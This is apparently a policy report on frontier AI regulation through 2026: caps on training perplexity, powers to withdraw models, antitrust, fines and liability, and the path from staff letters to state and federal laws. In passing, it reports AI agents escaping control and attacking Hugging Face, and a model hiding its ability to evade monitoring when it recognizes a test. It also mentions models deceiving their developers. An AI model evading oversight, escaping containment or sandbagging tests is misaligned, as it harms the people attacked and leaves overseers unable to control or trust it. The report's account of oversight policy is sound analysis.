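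In addition to loss, he proposed measuring a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would close the most obvious gap, but the extra measures are harder to standardize. For example, a model that recognizes a test could hide its ability to evade monitoring, but would have trouble hiding how well it predicts text.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reached a more favorable verdict two days before Kaplan's reply. It gave an extreme example of gaming: a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would spot this trick immediately, but would need to read the training code and data to catch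 subtler ones.

Their larger worry was overhang, meaning progress that companies discover but do not yet use. Researchers could keep inventing better training methods under the cap. If one company broke the cap, or governments lifted it suddenly, capabilities could jump almost to the level they would have reached without it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict work on better pretraining methods. Even without that restriction, they thought a cap would help if a reasonable third party administered it, because the time gained would be useful and companies could improve the standard later.

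Kaplan and Pachocki agree that perplexity should not be the only measure. Negotiating the numerical limits will be harder, because any limit restricts the company with the best score first, so each company has an incentive to favor a measure on which it appears to be behind.

### Powers to halt or withdraw a model

The EU has the clearest power to act against a particular general-purpose model, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The AI Office may first open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

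This power concerns a model's availability in the EU. If the Commission had a dangerous American model withdrawn, European customers would lose access, but the developer could still use it in California to help design the next one. The Code of Practice's commitment to stop when risks are unacceptable would also cover this internal use, but it is voluntary, and the company itself first judges whether the risks are unacceptable.

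| Jurisdiction | Power | Status | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Enacted | Concerns availability in the EU |
| China | Suspend a generative AI service that breaks the rules | Enacted | Covers services for the public, not unreleased models |
| South Korea | Order a developer to stop or correct a violation | Enacted | Requires a violation of the Act |
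| United States, federal | Use export controls to restrict access to a model | Enacted, but not designed for AI safety | Mainly concerns foreign access |
| California, New York and Illinois | None in their frontier AI laws | Absent | Courts could issue orders under other laws |
| United States, SAFE AI draft | Halt a model in an emergency; limit capability growth | Proposed | Most measures would start after 18 months |

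The vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks an injunction, so a judge could still restrict some of the company's conduct, but only after a court case about its past behavior.

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to the July statement because it would let the federal government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues describe no similar limit in the FRONTIER or MONITOR acts.

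A growth limit could apply even if no single model had failed a test. For example, regulators might let a developer's models improve by only ten points a year on an agreed capability scale, and refuse a model that gained twenty. Regulators would face the same measurement questions as OpenAI and Anthropic. If Congress passed the draft in June 2027 and the growth limits were among the measures with an 18-month delay, the limits would begin in December 2028. A US law would not bind developers with no American business, so the draft could provide only one country's part of an international system.

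### The antitrust obstacle

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, which could include agreeing to delay better products. Good intentions are not a sufficient defense; in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Participants in the 2023 expert workshop raised antitrust as an obstacle to cooperation between labs, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned it when he signed the July statement.

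On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

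Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of a conspiracy. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition, and the July statement is such a request. A company may also decide on its own to slow down. Kaplan described Pachocki's plan this way, with labs "individually" using the measure and adopting common limits. But if competitors exchange confidential figures, settle on one limit and promise each other to observe it, a court might well treat that as an agreement.

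Congress could remove most of this risk by imposing the limit itself or by exempting a defined kind of safety agreement. But companies could also use an exemption as cover for fixing prices or delaying products for commercial reasons. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Guidance could clarify which information companies may share, but customers could still sue.

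### Britain's proposed compact

An international agreement would also need governments willing to negotiate. On November 30, 2026, the day OpenAI published its proposal, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

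Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The announcement includes no limit on capabilities and no procedure for slowing development.

The compact is still a proposal, and the prime minister has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Independent checks could still be used to verify a later limit on development if countries agreed to let inspectors see models before release. The inspections would cover most frontier developers only if the United States and China accepted them.

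## Penalties and liability

A public authority can fine a developer for breaking a safety rule, even if nobody was hurt. Separately, people harmed by the developer's model can seek compensation, and the developer's legal duty to pay them is called liability. If a developer hid an attack in which its model shut down a hospital's computers, the state could fine the company for not reporting the incident and would keep the money. The hospital and its patients would have to bring their own claims for compensation.

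California and the EU can already fine frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will be able to from January 1, 2027. None of their frontier AI laws gives injured members of the public a right to compensation.

### The maximum fines

In all three states, the Attorney General seeks the fines in court. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the maximum for a first violation is $1 million in each state, and New York and Illinois raise it to $3 million for later violations. In the EU, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

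The table applies these limits to a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, or about $1.14 million an hour.

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (enacted) | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (enacted, start January 1, 2027) | Each state's Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.01%, then 0.03% | 53 minutes, then 2.6 hours |
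| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enacted, enforceable since August 2, 2026) | European Commission | $300 million | 3% | 11 days |

The state fines apply to each violation, but California would need to prove 300 violations to reach the EU's maximum, and New York or Illinois would need to prove 101. The EU's limit also rises with the developer's revenue. If revenue rose to $100 billion, the Commission could fine the developer $3 billion, while California's limit would still be $1 million per violation. Actual fines may be much lower than these maximums.

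In Illinois, a large frontier developer can be fined if it fails to publish a required report, hire an auditor, report an incident or follow its own safety framework, or if it makes false statements about its risks, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's list of violations is similar but omits the audit. Both states reserve these fines for large frontier developers, so a smaller company that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law but not face these fines.

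Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, which comes to $365,000 a year.

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets even smaller fines, of at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. China punishes breaches of its generative AI rules mainly under older laws. Its personal data law allows fines of up to 5% of the previous year's revenue, but it protects privacy and wouldn't apply to a company that merely skipped a test for dangerous capabilities.

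### Why researchers want developers to be liable

In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for developers to be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The main argument is that a company takes more care when it bears the cost of the risks it creates.

For example, a safeguard might cost $20 million and reduce the chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an average of $25 million in harm, so it is worth buying. A developer that would have to pay for the accident has a financial reason to buy the safeguard, but one that risks only a $1 million fine does not.

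Liability can also work when legislators don't know which precautions to require. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI made this point about S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill that would have held developers liable only if they failed to take the precautions it listed. The commentary argued that AI safety is still an unsolved technical problem, so nobody should be confident that a fixed list would protect the public. A developer that must pay for any harm it causes has a reason to keep looking for better methods after taking the listed precautions.

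The 2024 request resembles a negligence standard, under which a company pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability is tougher because a company must pay even if it was careful. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill for US states that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models. Injured people could sue individually or as a group within six years of discovering the injury. Developers could not force them into private arbitration or use contracts to make other companies pay the damages.

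### Proof, bankruptcy and open models

Critics object that harm from AI is often hard to trace. If criminals used a model to plan an attack on a power grid, the victims would have to show which model they used and that the attack would probably have failed without it. The best evidence may be in the developer's records, and the Future of Life Institute cites this as a reason for stricter liability. But strict liability removes only the need to prove carelessness. Victims would still need access to the records to show that the model caused their loss.

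A catastrophe could also cost more than any company can pay. If the developer in the earlier example had only $2 billion, it could not lose more than that in the accident. The safeguard would then save it $10 million on average, which would no longer justify spending $20 million. Liability is therefore weakest as an incentive to prevent the largest disasters, which most concern many of the researchers who ask for liability.

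Insurance can cover only limited losses. In November 2026 Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups. Companies tend to describe risks broadly to investors to protect themselves from later shareholder claims, but the problem is real. American nuclear operators deal with it by buying private insurance and promising to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability at that amount, so the public bears the remaining risk.

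The third objection concerns people who misuse or modify a model. *The Wrong Fix*, an attack on an early version of New York's RAISE Act by the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, compares the developer to a carmaker that must answer for every criminal who misuses one of its cars. The comparison works for misuse that nobody could have expected, but it is weaker when a developer knows from its own tests that its model can help someone make a weapon, since a carmaker can be liable for a fault it knew about.

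Open models are the hardest case, because a developer that has published the weights can no longer monitor or block users. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, on product liability, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. This exception may not help developers of open models much, because they can easily foresee that some users will remove the safeguards. A legislature that wants to keep open models available would need a separate rule for them, perhaps based on how much danger the release added.

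### Suing under existing American law

New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their frontier AI laws, according to Wilson Sonsini. California has no such bar. Only its Attorney General can seek SB 53's fines, but employees can sue over retaliation. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost liability provisions during the legislative process and was weakened after technology industry lobbying.

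People can still sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on any AI statute. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused their injury. If the developer published a safety framework and didn't follow it, plaintiffs can cite that as evidence of carelessness.

Hugging Face could prove who caused its losses more easily than most victims, because OpenAI has admitted that its models carried out the July attack. But nobody was physically hurt, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A person injured by a criminal who used a chatbot would clearly have an injury that courts recognize, but the developer could argue that the criminal was to blame.

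Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Courts developed it for physical goods and have disagreed about whether it covers software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot service, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The early ruling didn't decide whether the company was liable, and it doesn't bind other courts.

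### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals would change these rules, though none had become law by early December 2026.

- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues.
- **CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, including when AI agents cause harm, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
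- **Senate draft.** Negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- **AI as a product.** A bill described in Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* would settle the dispute over software. It would also stop AI companies from claiming the immunity that websites have for content posted by their users.
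- **RISE Act.** Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill would do the reverse, shielding developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models and what the models could do, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

The SAFE AI draft fits the Hugging Face attack well, since OpenAI did not intend its models to break into another company. It fits misuse less well, because a model that helps a terrorist with a weapon on request has done what its user wanted, and a court might not regard that action as unintended.

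The Senate draft's national duty of care would help injured people in states with weak laws. But if the federal law replaced SB 53 and similar state laws, states could lose the power to fine developers for failing to publish a framework or report an incident.

### The EU's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims for harm involving AI. If a company had breached a legal duty meant to prevent the harm, the directive would in some cases have let courts presume that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

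CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, published an argument for a single European liability system. It warns that developers can use contracts to pass their liability to customers. A start-up that adapts a large company's model, for example, might have to accept responsibility for any harm the adapted version causes.

The EU has passed a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

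Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A patient injured because a defective AI agent disabled hospital equipment might qualify, but Hugging Face would not, because it is a company. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. The exemption protects a volunteer who posts a model online, but probably not a large company that releases one as part of its business.

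### Fines and lawsuits so far

By early December 2026, no fines were publicly known under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. This is weak evidence that companies were complying, because the EU's power to fine was only four months old and outsiders would be unable to see many possible violations of SB 53. The California Attorney General's office is strengthening its in-house expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

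California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, the largest case so far, relies on older laws. The state sued on November 16 under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

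Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. That could violate SB 53, which provides for fines, if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. The older Unfair Competition Law offers more remedies, since it also lets a judge order OpenAI to change its practices and return money it obtained improperly.

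The fines under the older law are $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI defendants, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would come to $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. If it counted misleading statements to 100,000 customers separately, the fines could reach $500 million. In 2022, under the older law and a related one on false advertising, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

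Other states have also turned to general laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using a consumer-protection approach from an earlier case against Meta. Florida has asked for a much broader remedy, which would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

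The four advocacy groups that cited Anthropic's warning about insurance sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court has allowed an organization to meet this test by showing that it diverted staff and money to respond to the conduct it is suing over, so the groups may meet it too. Private plaintiffs cannot collect damages under the law, so a win could stop a dangerous project but would not compensate anyone already harmed.

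## How requests change on the way into law

Legislators weakened or dropped many of the requested safeguards when they wrote the laws. California and New York kept the duties to write a safety plan, publish it and report incidents through every round of drafting, but dropped provisions that would have let an official or a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release. Illinois copied the remaining duties and added an audit requirement.

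### S.B. 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

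The bill became weaker before it passed. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the Attorney General from seeking penalties before any harm occurred. The August amendments removed the agency and limited most penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but did not formally endorse it.

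OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047 and argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Two former employees replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They argued that Congress had made clear it would not pass meaningful rules, and that AI companies had already accepted most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments. They wrote that the main difference was that the bill would make companies prove they were keeping their promises. They also alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety procedures by releasing GPT-4 early in India.

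In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI sent Newsom another letter in support. They thought it was feasible for companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards.

Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill. Opponents included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher; and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Li argued that developers would stop sharing open models if they were held responsible for how others used them, which would hurt universities and small companies. The final bill partly met this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but the reasonable-care duty still applied to open models.

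### From the veto to SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on large models. He also complained that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting, and that it would apply strict standards even to a large system's most basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom then asked Li and two other scholars to lead the group that wrote the 2025 California report, so Li, who had criticized SB 1047, helped to design its successor. Wiener had introduced that successor, SB 53, in January 2025 as a short bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the transparency and incident-reporting duties in July, a few weeks after the final report recommended such measures. The July text also required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote.

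| | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, for fewer types of event |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and some contractors | Certain employees |
| Reports on each new model and on internal use | A yearly compliance statement | Yes |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
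| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Newsom's veto message doesn't fully explain these changes. He mainly objected that SB 1047 singled out large models, but SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test that exempts even more companies from the heaviest duties. The legislature removed the duties that would have cost companies the most or let a judge evaluate their safety decisions. The burden on companies therefore probably mattered at least as much as which models the bill covered.

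Supporters of the lighter approach say it suits the technology. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is weaker against a reasonable-care standard, which courts can apply to new technology without waiting for the legislature.

### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

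New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a version of the release rule that Newsom had vetoed. Hochul signed it on the condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, as New York governors often do. The March 2026 replacement changed the text substantially.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Companies that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
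| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, usually without an injury | Within 72 hours, usually only after an injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Specialist state office | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

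Most of the changes favored developers. For example, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and spent $500 million on training, but had nothing to sell, would have had every duty under the first text and has only the basic ones under the second. But the state gained an office with power to make rules, the threshold for a catastrophe fell by about half, and the 72-hour deadline was kept.

California's compromise thus spread to a state whose legislature had voted for a stronger bill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially identical".

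### Why the Illinois audit survived

Illinois legislators kept an audit requirement that California had removed. TechNet, a technology industry group, told a committee in May 2026 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, Dougherty reported. The House still passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

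OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. OpenAI's representative told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction of travel". For a company that already has to comply in California, a similar law elsewhere adds little burden and offers some protection against a very different law.

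The audit covers only compliance, which probably made the bill easier for companies to accept. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group, helped shape the bill but told Dougherty that he also wanted outside evaluators to judge whether models are ready for release.

Bullock sees another weakness in the law's enforcement. Illinois has no express power to write detailed rules for auditors, and he doubts that any state could run an audit program as well as the federal government. He does consider the audit provisions themselves well designed.

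### What OpenAI and Anthropic supported

The two companies have taken different positions on successive bills.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then judged it probably beneficial |
| SB 53 (2025) | Lobbied against it | Endorsed it |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed the negotiated law | Called the June version too broad, then welcomed the negotiated law |
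| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Supported |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Supported | Circulated its own draft |

OpenAI may have come to take the risks more seriously, or it may have accepted light rules to avoid heavier ones. Its record fits both explanations. By 2026 it was supporting an audit requirement in Illinois, which is hard to describe as mere resistance. However, it also backed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have displaced the Illinois law.

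Anthropic supported state laws earlier and more often, but also asked for changes that weakened S.B. 1047. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of those changes but praised the company for making specific requests, whereas OpenAI had, in their view, offered excuses.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It required outside evaluation of AI companies but let evaluators certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

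The draft would have required the court to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, quoted by Hashim, objected that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have displaced the three state frontier laws and prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards later, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

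Anthropic had a reasonable interest in court review. In June the government had effectively forced it to withdraw a model without due process, using powers that Bullock thinks may be open to legal challenge. But a bill can let a company appeal quickly without requiring the judge to weigh only one side's harm. Hashim criticized the draft but preferred its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

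Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption has been the main federal threat to the state laws, and its supporters have gradually asked for less.

| Date | Proposal | State laws affected | Outcome |
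|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | AI laws in general, for ten years | The House passed it; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Addition to a defense bill | AI laws in general | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act |
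| July 2026 | First FRONTIER Act | Frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Referred to committees |
| December 2026 | FRONTIER (revised), MONITOR and SAFE AI | None that is stronger than the federal rules | Proposed |

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were looking for a new way to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When Congress did not act, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked White House officials to recommend legislation that would override conflicting state laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The order could expose states to lawsuits, but only Congress or a court can displace a state law.

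Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) presented it as a way to turn the leading state rules on transparency, audits and retaliation into national standards. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

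Lawyers disagreed about how much this phrase covered. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concluded that it could override all three frontier laws. Bullock thought a court would probably read it more broadly, because the draft defined development as everything a company does to a model before deployment. A state law requiring tests for racial bias before release might also have been overridden, even though such a law has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. No earlier federal statute had used the phrase, so companies and states would have had to wait for judges to interpret it.

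Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replacing state rules on the same subjects. The federal government can hire more experts than Illinois can, and he argued that it needs to start building that expertise before an emergency. Safety advocates were less satisfied, and one group said the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

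Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the narrower preemption and, in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The main argument for preemption is that 50 different state laws would slow American companies and help China. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, replies that many of the world's leading AI companies have stayed in California since its law, SB 53, took effect. This is fair evidence that SB 53 did not drive them out, but it is little evidence of the effects of stricter laws or of 50 conflicting ones.

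None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Preemption could still return, because the Senate draft under negotiation in the fall would have overridden state AI laws.

### The federal bills after the midterms

By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027.

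| Proposal | Sponsors | Republican sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | None; Obernolte co-led the July version and is still in talks |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | None |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Maloy |

Maloy's support for the bill shows why some Republicans dislike preemption. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Jacobs, 2026), she welcomes the room the bill leaves for her state, Utah, to set safeguards.

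Bills still pending in early January will expire. Senate Democrats are already debating how to act quickly, and one senator has proposed a special committee on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The president must also sign them, or two-thirds of each house must vote to override a veto. A bill with one Republican sponsor is therefore far from becoming law, even in a Democratic Congress.

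Trahan argues that voters have demanded rules. She points out that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers and chose limits in all but one. But a vote on where to put a data center is weak evidence of support for audits or licensing. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but strong AI legislation had still become much more likely.

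### Did staff requests cause any of this?

Many of these laws and bills followed a letter or warning from AI company staff, but the timing alone is weak evidence of influence. The strength of the evidence varies widely from case to case.

| Possible influence | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* on a bill to monitor self-improving AI | The sponsors say the bill responds to it | Documented |
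| The California expert report on SB 53 | The bill adopted its main recommendations, and a legislative record traces them to it | Documented, but mainly the influence of academics |
| SB 53 on the Great American AI Act | Near-identical wording | Documented, but the influence of one legislature on another |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation on the Senate negotiations | Sources cited by a news report | Plausible, but not confirmed by a public record |
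| The Right to Warn letter on whistleblower protection in S.B. 1047 | The California Senate passed a version with this protection two weeks before the letter | Ruled out as the origin |
| *Pacing the Frontier* or the Hugging Face break-in on the Illinois audit | The governor signed the law before either event | Ruled out |

The clearest case is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act from Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, states that the bill "responds directly to Pacing the Frontier". The bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do AI research and let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on this ability.

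This bill also changed the request. The signers had asked for help developing ways to control the speed of AI development, but the bill would only measure that speed. Measurement is a necessary first step, but it would not give anyone a way to slow development. The announcement also cites an AI system's escape from a test the month before, so the staff letter was not the only reason even for this bill.

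Some of the Great American AI Act's transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53, according to Bullock. The shared wording is good evidence of where the text came from, but not of why legislators wanted it. The drafters still changed important definitions. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), notes that under the draft an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm. This closed a large gap in the state laws, but the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

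Researchers and advocates were more directly involved in the FRONTIER Act. Representative Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the June draft, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. Peters did not say who suggested which changes, and company lobbyists were also commenting on the draft.

Incidents explain the timing of legislation better than letters do. Specialists had supported outside audits and incident reporting since at least 2023, and the employees' letters of 2024 did not save S.B. 1047. Bullock reports that Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to support a federal bill. A sponsor of the Illinois law also mentioned Mythos when the governor signed the law. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the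 largest developers to be able to shut down their systems, according to Lieu's office. S.B. 1047 had included that requirement before the bill failed two years earlier.

Staff accounts and incidents can also reinforce each other. A break-in makes an employee's earlier warning more believable, and the employee can explain whether the break-in was an accident or part of a pattern. The September letter to the Senate, organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation, cited both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as reasons for binding standards.

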